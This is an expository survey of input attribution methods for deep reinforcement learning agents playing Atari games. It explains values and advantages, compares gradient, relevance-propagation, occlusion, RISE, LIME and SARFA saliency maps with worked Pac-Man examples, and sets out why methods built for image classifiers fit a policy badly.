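# Input attribution for deep reinforcement learning agents: explaining what an agent does, not only which inputs matter

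## What does a game-playing agent compute, and what is there to explain?

Input attribution techniques explain a neural network's output by scoring how strongly each part of the input influenced it. When the input is an image, the scores form a heat map called a saliency map. Researchers developed these techniques largely on image classifiers, networks that assign a label such as "robin" to a photograph. From about 2015, they also applied the techniques to deep reinforcement learning agents, mostly ones that play Atari video games.

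Each move a game-playing agent makes changes the next picture it receives, and the consequences may take thousands of steps to show in the score, whereas a classifier is finished once it produces a label. What an attribution can explain about an agent therefore depends on what its network computes.

### Rewards, values and advantages

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in discrete time steps. At step $t$ the agent receives a state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$ from a set of actions. It then receives a numerical reward $r_t$ and the next state. In an Atari game the reward is usually the change in the score. The agent's policy, $\pi$, maps the current state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

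Training aims at a policy that collects a lot of reward over time, including reward that arrives late. The standard measure is the discounted return:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number above 0 and at most 1. When it is below 1, a reward loses the same proportion of its worth with every step of delay. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained their agents with $\gamma = 0.99$, at which a reward twenty steps away keeps about 82% of its worth. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used 0.95 for one of their Pac-Man agents, at which the same reward keeps about 36%. The experimenter's choice of $\gamma$ therefore partly determines how far ahead a pellet can be and still affect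 a move.

Three further quantities build on the return. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. The state-value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return it can expect from the state as such, which equals the average of the Q-values weighted by the policy's own probabilities. The advantage is the difference between them:

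$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose Pac-Man is at a fork where going left has a Q-value of 12 and going right a Q-value of 8, and the policy goes left three times in four. The state-value is then 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 8 = 11, so left has an advantage of +1 and right an advantage of −3. Weighted by the same probabilities, the advantages always sum to zero. The advantage measures only what the choice adds to the state-value, so it can be close to zero for every action in an excellent state, where the choice makes little difference.

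*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) shows the difference. Its network has one stream of layers for the state-value and another for the advantages, and the paper presents a saliency map for each on the racing game Enduro. With no car in front, the value map lit up on the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and on the score display, while the advantage map stayed mostly dark. With a car immediately ahead, the advantage map lit up as well. Two frames from one game are only an illustration, but they show that we can't say what matters in a frame without specifying which output we mean.

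### What comes out of the network

Agents in this literature fall into two families. Value-based agents estimate how good each action is and act on the estimates. The best known is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. Images go in, and one number comes out for every valid action: the network's estimate of that action's Q-value. To play, the agent takes the action with the largest number. In training it sometimes acts at random instead, so that it also tries moves it does not yet rate highly. After each move, the training procedure pushes the output for the chosen action towards

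$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

that is, towards the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state $s'$. Nobody supplies a correct action at any point, whereas a classifier learns from correct labels. The design has lasted: the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still prints a slightly larger version of it as its example of an Atari network.

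Scores differ greatly in scale from game to game, so Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. The network's outputs therefore do not estimate points, and training does not distinguish large rewards from small ones of the same sign. If the agent passes up a ghost worth many points for a pellet worth few, the reason may be that both rewards counted as 1 in training.

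Actor-critic agents, the other family, compute the policy directly. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) presented the version called A3C. Its network typically has two sets of outputs on top of shared layers. The actor outputs a probability for each action, and the critic outputs a single number that estimates the state-value. Training uses the critic to judge the agent's actions. It adds the discounted rewards of the next few steps to the critic's discounted estimate for the state where those steps end, then subtracts the critic's estimate for the state where they began. The result estimates the advantage of the first action, and if it is positive, the update makes that action more probable. During play, only the actor's output determines the move, so a part of the screen can change the critic's estimate a great deal without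 affecting the agent's behaviour.

A2C is the same method as A3C, except that its parallel copies run in step. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which changes the training rule so that there is no benefit to moving an action's probability too far from its old value, for instance by more than 20% in the favourable direction. Agents trained with any of the three methods produce the same outputs to explain, namely action probabilities and a value estimate.

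The actor does not produce probabilities in one go. Its last layer gives each action an unrestricted number $z_i$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one logit rises and the others stay the same, the probability of every other action falls. An attribution that measures changes in logits can therefore disagree with one that measures changes in probabilities on the same frame. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because these gave sharper maps. Chen and colleagues reported most of their results for scores taken after the softmax.

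The two families also get mixed up in practice. Chen and colleagues state their definitions for DQNs and apply the softmax to Q-values when they want values that behave like probabilities. But the agents they test on Atari images are ready-made A3C agents from the code of Greydanus and colleagues. An A3C agent's action outputs are logits, which do not predict reward. It is therefore worth checking which kind of number any agent's saliency map describes.

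### The Atari test bed

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that connects a learning agent to an emulated Atari 2600, a 1977 home console with more than 500 games. The screen is 160 by 210 pixels, with 128 colours. The agent can choose from 18 actions, made up of nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed. Most games need fewer, and the Farama Foundation lists four for Breakout (do nothing, fire, right and left).

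Researchers argued that these games made a good benchmark because they vary widely, each was made to challenge human players, and people with no stake in the experiments designed them. They also run fast, at up to 6,000 frames per second, compared with 60 on the real console. The benchmark then became famous through DQN, which *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes as the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of the games.

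Agents seldom receive the raw screen. The usual preprocessing converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacks the last four frames, because a single frame cannot show which way a ball is moving. The input is then 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, and each screen position appears in it four times. Greydanus and colleagues instead gave their agents one frame of 80 by 80 pixels at a time and a memory layer that carries information forward from earlier frames. A saliency map of the current frame leaves out whatever that memory holds, a limitation they acknowledged and explored only in preliminary experiments.

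One of the Pac-Man agents that Chen and colleagues trained takes a grid of 20 by 11 squares as input instead of pixels. The input has a separate table of zeros and ones for each of six kinds of game element, and it covers the last two frames. So "feature" in this field can mean a pixel, a patch of pixels, a whole object or a square on a grid.

Five games come up again and again:

- In Breakout the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. A player who opens a tunnel through the wall can let the ball run loose behind it.
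- Pong is table tennis against a paddle under the computer's control.
- In Space Invaders the player shoots at rows of descending aliens from behind shields.
- Ms. Pac-Man collects pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts, except for a short time after eating a power pellet, when she can eat them.
- In Amidar the player covers the lines of a grid while dodging enemies.

Researchers studying explanation chose these games partly because agents already existed for them, with public code and known scores. The input is an image, so methods for image classifiers carry over with little change. The screens show a few objects whose roles are easy to learn, so readers can quickly form an opinion of a saliency map, though this familiarity can also lead them to see their own strategy in it. Researchers can also alter the game. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) used rebuilt versions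 of Breakout and Amidar in which the experimenter can move the bricks or the enemies and watch what the agent does.

The original games contain no randomness. According to Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, an agent can therefore reach top scores by memorising a sequence of moves while ignoring the screen. Current versions counter this by default with "sticky actions", which means that a quarter of the time the console repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent has just chosen. Much of the work on saliency predates that default or doesn't use sticky actions.

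### Four questions about one move

Suppose Pac-Man is at a corner. Corridors with pellets lead west and north, and a ghost is approaching from the east. The network's Q-values are 12 for west, 11 for north and 2 for east, and the agent goes west. A request to explain this move could mean at least four things.

Asking why Pac-Man goes west could mean asking which inputs matter for that action, which is the question ordinary attribution addresses. A researcher can erase one pellet at a time from the input and measure how the Q-value of west changes. Suppose erasing a far pellet, which Pac-Man could reach by either corridor, lowers the Q-values of west and north by 3 each, while erasing a near pellet in the western corridor lowers west by 2 and leaves north unchanged. An attribution for "go west" then gives the far pellet a score of 3 and the near one a score of 2, so the far pellet appears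 brighter on the attribution map.

The same scores are misleading if we want to know why the agent chose west over north. Without the far pellet, west still leads north by 9 to 8, but without the near pellet, north leads by 11 to 10. The choice therefore depends on the near pellet, even though it is the dimmer of the two on the map for west. Chen and colleagues make the general point that attribution applied directly to an agent tells us about the chosen action but not why the agent preferred it to the others. A researcher could find out by making a second map for north and subtracting it from the first. In the example, this correctly gives the far pellet 0 and the near pellet 2. But most published maps show only one action or combine all the actions.

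A useful test of an explanation is whether a reader could work out the agent's next action from it, even though anyone who has the network can run it and see the move. A map for "go west" starts from an action that somebody has already read off the network. Without that label, the map shows a bright pellet and perhaps a bright ghost, and the reader has to know already that Pac-Man chases pellets and runs from ghosts. A pellet to the north should draw the agent north and a ghost in the same square should drive it away, yet the two can be equally bright. Chen and colleagues built their method around this test, by giving each feature an action instead of a number.

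The last possible meaning is why this agent scores well over whole games. The ghost may determine every turn the agent makes at this corner, while the high score comes from a memorized route. Greydanus and colleagues note that agents sometimes earn high rewards for the wrong reasons, by exploiting accidents of their environment. An attribution for the critic's output or for a Q-value comes closest to answering this question, but both outputs are forecasts and can be wrong. Erasing the ghost from the input also changes only what the network receives, so the ghost is still in the maze and can still catch Pac-Man. To measure how seeing the ghost affects the score, someone would have to let the agent play on with the ghost erased from its input and compare its score with that of normal play.

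## How do the main methods score the parts of a frame?

Gradient-based methods score the parts of a frame by the derivatives of one of the network's outputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output backwards through the layers. Perturbation-based methods alter the frame, run the network again and measure how the output changes. The amount of computing each method needs is easiest to compare by counting passes through the network. A forward pass computes the outputs from a frame, and a backward pass works from an output back to the pixels and takes roughly as much computing.

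### Which output to explain

The user first has to choose which output to explain. For a Q-network, *Towards Behavior-Level Explanation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the first version of the paper by Chen and colleagues, defines two candidates: the raw Q-value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, and the action's post-softmax score, $P(s,a)$, which is the probability that a softmax over the Q-values assigns to it.

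The two candidates rank the pellets at Pac-Man's corner differently. With Q-values of 12 for west, 11 for north and 2 for east, the post-softmax score of west is 0.73. Erasing the far pellet lowers the Q-values of west and north equally, so this score hardly changes. Erasing the near pellet lowers only the Q-value of west, so the score falls to 0.27. On a map for the post-softmax score, the near pellet is therefore brighter and the far pellet almost disappears.

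The softmax makes the scores depend on the scale of the Q-values. If every Q-value in the example were a tenth as large, the agent would still go west, but erasing the near pellet would lower the post-softmax score by 0.05 instead of 0.46. The scale of the Q-values depends partly on how the experimenter scaled the rewards in training.

With an actor-critic agent, the user can compute a map for a logit, a probability or the critic's value estimate, or for a layer before the outputs. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) computed their gradient and blur maps for the last hidden layer, whose 512 numbers the network uses to calculate its outputs. Such a map covers whatever the layer encodes rather than a particular action.

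### Gradient-based methods

Write $\phi(s)$ for the chosen output and $s_i$ for the $i$-th number in the input. The plain gradient scores each input by its derivative:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial \phi(s)}{\partial s_i}$$

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, explain the idea through a linear approximation. Near the current frame, $Q(s,a) \approx w \cdot s + b$, where the weights $w$ are the derivatives. If a pixel has a large derivative, a slight change in its brightness changes the Q-value a lot. One forward and one backward pass yield all 28,224 derivatives of a stacked Atari input, so no other method here takes less compute. Papers on Atari agents often call the result Jacobian saliency, after the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input.

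The user also has to make a few decisions about how to draw the map. Four stacked frames produce four sets of scores, which the user can show separately or combine. Beylier and colleagues take absolute values, which hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the output. Chen and colleagues multiply each derivative by the pixel's own value. They argue that the derivative measures only local influence, while the product describes the pixel's contribution to the output. With this method, a black pixel scores 0 whatever its derivative, because its value is 0.

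Plain gradient maps tend to be noisy. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by computing the gradient on many copies of the frame, each with different random disturbances $\epsilon_n$ added to its pixels, and averaging the results:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial \phi(s+\epsilon_n)}{\partial s_i}, \qquad \epsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

The user sets the number of copies $N$ and the strength of the disturbance $\sigma$. Beylier and colleagues used 20 copies and $\sigma = 0.1$, so each map takes 20 forward and 20 backward passes. A very small $\sigma$ leaves the map as noisy as before, and a large one averages over frames that the agent would never see in play.

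Averaging does not help where the output has levelled off. Suppose the output rises in step with a pixel's value until that value reaches 1 and stays flat afterwards, and the pixel is now at 2. The derivative is 0, although setting the pixel to 0 would lower the output by 1. Integrated gradients solves this by starting from a baseline frame $s_b$, often an all-black one, and adding up the derivatives along a straight line to the actual frame:

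$$\text{IG}_i = (s_i - s_{b,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \phi\big(s_b + \alpha(s - s_b)\big)}{\partial s_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is 0.5, so the pixel's score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the drop. The scores of all the pixels always sum to $\phi(s) - \phi(s_b)$. If west has a Q-value of 12 in the actual frame and 4 in the baseline frame, the scores sum to 8.

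A program approximates the integral by averaging the derivatives at points along the line, and each point requires a forward and a backward pass. The choice of baseline affects the map more than the number of points does. Any pixel that has the same value in the frame and the baseline scores 0, because the factor in front of the integral is 0. The background of most Atari games is close to black, so with a black baseline an empty corridor scores close to 0 even if the agent made its move because the corridor was empty.

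### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the value of the chosen output and divides it among the neurons one layer down. It repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Beylier and colleagues give the general rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}} R_j$$

$R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in the upper layer, and $q_{ij}$ is how much neuron $i$ in the lower layer contributed to neuron $j$. Each lower neuron receives a fraction of $R_j$ proportional to its contribution. If a neuron with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons below, they get 4 and 2. The fractions sum to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Computing a basic map takes one forward pass and one backward pass, but it requires every weight and activation in the network.

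The user chooses how to define a contribution. The obvious definition is the lower neuron's activation times the weight of the connection, but this can inflate the scores when contributions have opposite signs. With contributions of 2 and −1, the same relevance of 6 splits into 12 and −6. For their Atari agents, Beylier and colleagues used a rule that divides relevance among the positive contributions only, so their maps show what raised an output but not what lowered it. At the first layer, they instead divided relevance in proportion to the squared weights. This rule doesn't depend on a pixel's brightness, so black pixels can receive relevance too.

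They also split the calculation into two steps. They first passed relevance from the output to the last hidden layer and kept the neurons that accounted for 90% of it. They then ran a separate sweep from each of those neurons down to the pixels, which adds one sweep for every neuron kept. On a custom version of Pong, the resulting maps placed more of their relevance on the balls and paddles than the other methods did. Those methods all placed over 60% of their scores on the background. Maps that focus on the balls and paddles are easier to read, but a network may also be using the background.

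### Occlusion and blurring

Perturbation-based methods only require that somebody can run the network, so they work on agents whose weights are secret. Occlusion is the oldest of them. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus applied it to image classifiers in 2014. It replaces part of the frame by a baseline value and records the change in the output. In its simplest form, OC-1, it replaces one feature at a time:

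$$\text{score}_i = \phi(s) - \phi(s_{-i})$$

Here $s_{-i}$ is the frame with feature $i$ replaced. A positive score means replacing the feature lowers the output. OC-N replaces $N$ features at once and divides the change in output equally among them.

Scoring a frame this way takes one forward pass for the untouched frame and one for each part replaced. An 84 by 84 frame needs 7,056 further passes if the program blanks one position at a time across all four stacked frames, and 1,764 if it blanks patches of 2 by 2 pixels. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) reports that black occlusion took 10.9 seconds per map for single pixels and 2.8 seconds for 2 by 2 patches.

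Patch size affects the scores as well as the speed. A network will probably still recognise a ghost with one pixel missing, so single-pixel scores can understate the whole ghost's effect. A large patch may cover both a ghost and a pellet and give them the same score. If either of two pellets is enough to draw Pac-Man west, erasing only one changes nothing, so both score 0.

Chen and colleagues observe that each method is accurate only for the kind of change it is built on. The plain gradient is accurate for a tiny change to the frame, integrated gradients for replacing the whole frame with the baseline, and OC-1 for removing a single feature. If the network were linear, one set of scores could cover all these changes. Readers of a saliency map rarely have one specific change in mind, and they may apply the map to changes that the method never calculated.

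A baseline value also puts something new into the frame. Greydanus and colleagues give the example of a grey square that makes a classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. They blur the frame instead. Their perturbation around pixel $(i,j)$ mixes the original frame $I$ with a blurred copy $A(I)$:

$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot (1 - M) + A(I) \odot M$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask $M$ is a bell-shaped spot centred on $(i,j)$ with a variance of 25, so the share of the blurred copy falls to about 61% of its peak five pixels from the centre and to 14% at ten pixels. If the ball in Pong lies under the spot, the blur spreads out its pixels and the network receives less exact information about its position. Blurring a patch of even colour changes nothing, so empty background scores close to 0.

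Their score compares all the logits before and after the blur, where $z$ is the list of logits for the original frame and $z'$ the list for the blurred one:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert z - z' \rVert^2$$

The score is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits. Squaring removes the sign, so a bright region may have made the chosen action more or less likely. The sum also counts changes that don't affect behaviour. If a blur turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0 and −1, the score is 1.5, even though the action probabilities do not change.

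Greydanus and colleagues centre the blur on every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarge the resulting map to the size of the frame. On their 80 by 80 frames, this takes 16 × 16 = 256 perturbed passes instead of 6,400. They use the same passes to make a second map for the critic, where each score is half the squared change in the value estimate. They draw the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red. Later papers, including the one by Huber and colleagues, call the method "noise sensitivity".

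### Masking whole objects

Iyer and colleagues argue that people cannot make sense of scores for single pixels, and they score objects. Their program finds the objects by template matching: it slides a small reference picture, such as one of a ghost, across the screen and marks the places where the two agree. It then paints over one object at a time in the background colour and subtracts:

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

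Here $s_o$ is the frame without the object. The score keeps its sign, so a positive value means that the object raises the reward the network predicts for the action, as a pellet might, and a negative value means that the object lowers it, as a ghost might. Iyer and colleagues count $2k$ forward passes for $k$ objects, which falls to $k+1$ if the program stores the result for the untouched frame. With a dozen objects on the screen, this takes far less computation than blanking thousands of pixels. However, somebody has to supply the templates, and anything without a template gets no score.

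Researchers can also alter objects instead of removing them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) does this in a game with tanks, forts and cities, turning friends into enemies and big objects into small ones, and draws a separate map for each type of change. It rescales the maps by the largest value that each type reached over 16,855 episodes. Without a common scale, equal brightness on two maps does not mean equal influence.

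### Random combinations: RISE and LIME

Erasing one feature at a time misses features that can substitute for each other, like the two pellets, either of which is enough to draw Pac-Man west. RISE and LIME, which both come from work on classifiers, hide random combinations of features instead.

In RISE, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image by random masks whose values run from 0, which turns a pixel black, to 1, which leaves it alone. To make a mask, the program fills a small grid with ones and zeros, where each cell is 1 with probability $p$. It enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random number of pixels. The smooth enlargement avoids sharp edges that could themselves affect the network. After running the network on $N$ masked images, the program scores each pixel as

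$$S_i = \frac{1}{N \cdot \mathbb{E}[M_i]} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \phi(s \odot M_n)\, M_{n,i}$$

where $M_{n,i}$ is the value of mask $n$ at pixel $i$ and $\mathbb{E}[M_i]$ is its average over masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) offers a simpler reading. If the masks contained only zeros and ones, the score would be the average output over the masked images in which that pixel is visible. Because it is an average and not a difference, a pixel that has no influence scores about as much as the average masked image, not 0. Only the differences between pixels on one map are informative.

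RISE needs one forward pass per mask, and the user chooses $N$, $p$ and the size of the small grid. Huber and colleagues tried between 500 and 3,000 masks on Atari agents. Under a limit of three seconds per map, their best setting was 1,000 masks made from 8 by 8 grids with $p = 0.5$, which took about 1.5 seconds per map. Each grid cell then covers roughly 10 by 10 pixels, so a pellet tends to share its score with its surroundings. Since the masks are random, a second run gives a slightly different map.

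LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, first cuts the image into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. The program greys out random subsets of them and runs the network on each altered image. It then fits a linear model to the results. Write $z_k = 1$ if superpixel $k$ is visible and $z_k = 0$ if it is grey, and let $\phi(z)$ be the network's output on the altered image. The program looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

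$$\sum_{z} e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2}\, \big(\phi(z) - w \cdot z\big)^2$$

where $D(z)$ is the distance between the altered image and the original. The exponential factor makes images close to the original count for more. The weight $w_k$ is the score of superpixel $k$, and a negative weight marks evidence against the output. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of superpixels that may have a weight, so that a person can take in the result.

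The number of altered images sets the number of passes through the network. Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes in 2016 to explain one prediction of a large image classifier. Huber and colleagues needed up to 33.6 seconds on the much smaller Atari networks, depending mostly on the algorithm that cut the frame into superpixels. That algorithm also affects the map, because every pixel in a superpixel gets the same score, and a small ball may end up in one superpixel with the background behind it. The linear model may not fit well, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that its error on the altered images can be measured and reported, a check that most saliency maps lack.

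### SARFA: scoring only what concerns the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) keeps the perturbations but changes the score. In its chess example, the best move sends White's bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. Removing White's own queen lowers the values of all moves about equally, so the queen does little to explain this particular move. Removing a certain black pawn raises the value of a different bishop move without changing the value of the move played. Methods that measure the overall change in the outputs highlight both pieces, while the paper's method, SARFA ("specific and relevant feature attribution"), is meant to highlight neither.

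The calculation begins with the chosen action $\hat{a}$. Puri and colleagues compute its post-softmax score in the original state $s$ and in the perturbed state $s'$ and subtract:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$$

If a perturbation shifts every Q-value by the same amount, as removing the white queen roughly does, $\Delta p$ is close to 0. Next they leave out the chosen action and apply a softmax to the rest:

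$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a' \neq \hat{a}} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

They compare these distributions before and after the perturbation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that is 0 for identical distributions and grows without limit as they move apart. They then convert it into a similarity $K$ between 0 and 1:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat{a}} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a) \ln \frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}$$

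The final score is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and $K$, an average that is low whenever either of the two is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The scores depend heavily on the scoring rule, as the example of Pac-Man in the corner shows. Suppose erasing the ghost raises the Q-value of east from 2 to 10 and leaves the other Q-values unchanged. The table applies three rules to the same perturbations. The squared change is computed on Q-values instead of logits.

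| Erased | Q-values after (west, north, east) | Drop in Q of west | Half the squared change | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far pellet | 9, 8, 2 | 3 | 9 | 0.0005 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| Near pellet | 10, 11, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Ghost | 12, 11, 10 | 0 | 32 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Each rule ranks a different object highest. SARFA's top object is the near pellet, which determined the choice between west and north. SARFA gives the ghost a low score by design, because the ghost mainly affects an action that the agent did not take. An explanation of why Pac-Man did not go east would need to rank the ghost highest.

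The formula is unreliable when $\Delta p$ is negative, which happens whenever erasing a feature makes the chosen action more probable. Puri and colleagues state that scores lie between 0 and 1 but give no rule for this case. With $\Delta p = -0.2$, the harmonic mean is −0.5 when $K = 1$, +0.4 when $K = 0.1$, and undefined when $K = 0.2$ because the denominator is 0. Anyone who programs SARFA has to add a rule, such as setting the score to 0 when $\Delta p$ is negative.

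The appendix of Huber and colleagues defines $K$ as the divergence, without converting it into a similarity, which reverses its effect. The near pellet does not change the balance between north and east, so its divergence is 0, and under this definition its score would be 0 instead of 0.63.

SARFA takes as many passes as the perturbation method it uses. For chess, Puri and colleagues remove one piece at a time and compare only moves that are legal both before and after. For Atari, they use the blur and the A3C agents from Greydanus and colleagues. Those agents have no Q-values, and the paper does not specify what replaces them, though logits would be the natural substitute. Like the other methods that only remove things, SARFA cannot assign importance to an empty square, even when the move depends on that square being empty. Puri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

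The table below lists the methods as their inventors or the Atari studies above used them.

| Method | What changes in the input | Output explained | Needs the network's internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Nothing; the derivative describes a tiny change | Any single output | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise on every pixel | Any single output | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | The whole frame, in steps from a baseline | Any single output | Yes |
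| LRP | Nothing | Any single output | Yes |
| Occlusion | One feature or patch, set to a baseline value | Any single output | No |
| Blur (Greydanus and colleagues) | A soft spot around every fifth pixel | All logits together, or the value estimate | No |
| Object masking (Iyer and colleagues) | One object, painted in the background colour | Q-value of the chosen action | No |
| RISE | Random areas, darkened | Any single output | No |
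| LIME | Random sets of superpixels, greyed out | Any single output | No |
| SARFA | One piece removed, or one spot blurred | Q-values of all actions, through two softmaxes | No |

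## Why do methods built for image classifiers fit a policy badly?

All of these methods will produce a map for a game-playing agent, because an agent's network, like a classifier's, turns an image into a short list of numbers. Critics have given four reasons to distrust these maps. The network's outputs can mix how good the situation is with how good the action is, a score for one action ignores the alternatives, the altered frames may be impossible in the game, and each action is part of a sequence. Most of these problems also affect classifiers. Choosing a better output to explain largely fixes the first two problems, but it does nothing about impossible frames and little about sequences.

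### Two kinds of value in one number

A Q-value is the state-value plus the advantage. A feature can therefore raise the Q-value by making the whole situation better or by making one action better than the others. Huber and colleagues call this ambiguity an inherent property of value-based agents and note that people who draw saliency maps for such agents often ignore it.

Suppose an agent goes left because its Q-values for going left, going right and staying are 2, 1 and 0. Removing feature 1, perhaps the display of remaining lives, lowers all three values by 1. Removing feature 2, perhaps a pellet on the left, lowers only the value of going left, to 1, which ties it with going right.

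| Score | Feature 1 removed: Q = (1, 0, −1) | Feature 2 removed: Q = (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the Q-value of left | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half the squared change in all outputs | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in the post-softmax score of left | 0 | 0.24 |
| SARFA | 0 | 0.39 |

Raw occlusion does not distinguish the two features. The squared change is three times as large for feature 1 as for feature 2 because it counts shifts that all the actions share. The post-softmax score of left stays at 0.67 without feature 1 but falls to 0.42 without feature 2. SARFA also ranks feature 2 higher. Removing feature 2 does not alter the balance between right and stay, so the similarity $K$ is 1, and the SARFA score is the harmonic mean of 1 and 0.24, which is 0.39.

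We can also split the drop of 1.0 in left's Q-value into two parts: the change in the average of the three Q-values and the change in left's lead over that average. At the start, the average is 1 and left's lead is 1. Removing feature 1 lowers the average to 0 and leaves the lead at 1, so the whole drop is a shift common to all the actions. Removing feature 2 lowers the average by only a third and left's lead by two thirds.

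The average is a more useful reference here than the state-value. If an agent always takes the best action, the state-value equals the highest Q-value, so the advantage of the chosen action is 0 in every frame and its map is blank. Wang and colleagues built both versions into their two-stream network and preferred the average, though they did so because it made training more stable.

They also report that, for an agent trained on the submarine game Seaquest, the best action's Q-value exceeded the second best's by about 0.04 on average, while the average state-value was about 15. An object that shifted every Q-value by 1% would change each by about 0.15, almost four times the gap between the top two actions. A map of raw Q-values for such an agent could easily reflect almost entirely state-value.

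Classifiers have a version of this problem. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the image to all of a classifier's logits changes every logit's gradient but not the predictions, because the softmax cancels the addition. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to distort a heat map, adding to every logit a quantity that depends on one corner of a late layer. The map computed from the logits then mislocated a soccer ball, while the map computed after the softmax did not change.

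Training a classifier does not constrain the part that all its logits share, so that part has no meaning. A DQN, however, is trained to predict future reward with each output, so the shared part estimates how well the game is going. Explaining that estimate is legitimate, but it does not explain why the agent went left. An A3C agent's logits are like a classifier's in this respect, because its critic has a separate output. The full objection therefore applies only to value-based agents.

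For A3C agents, it still matters which output a map describes. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because the maps were sharper, but that is weak evidence that the choice was right. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradient maps of logits look orderly because the logits happen to encode how typical an image is of its class, which is separate from how the network tells the classes apart. They recommend that pixel-deletion tests measure changes in probability or accuracy instead of logits.

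Moving to the post-softmax score removes the shared part exactly, as its derivative shows:

$$\frac{\partial P(s,a)}{\partial s_i} = P(s,a)\left(\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s_i} - \sum_b P(s,b)\,\frac{\partial Q(s,b)}{\partial s_i}\right)$$

The bracket contains the chosen action's derivative minus a weighted average over all the actions. Whatever affects all of them equally cancels.

The repair still depends on the scale of the Q-values because it uses a softmax. If there are only two actions, with Q-values 0.04 apart as in Seaquest, removing a feature that reverses their order lowers the score by only 0.02. Very large gaps between Q-values also hide changes. With Q-values of 20, 10 and 0, removing a feature that halves the top action's margin lowers its score by less than 0.01.

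### Why this action and not another?

A reader can check a classifier's map for "robin" by finding the robin in the picture. A map for the action "left" can't be checked this way, because no part of an Atari screen corresponds to "left". An object that is bright on that map may favour other directions just as much, like the far pellet at Pac-Man's corner. Chen and colleagues add that many agents sample their actions from a probability distribution, so an explanation of such an agent has to cover the actions it might have taken as well as the one it took.

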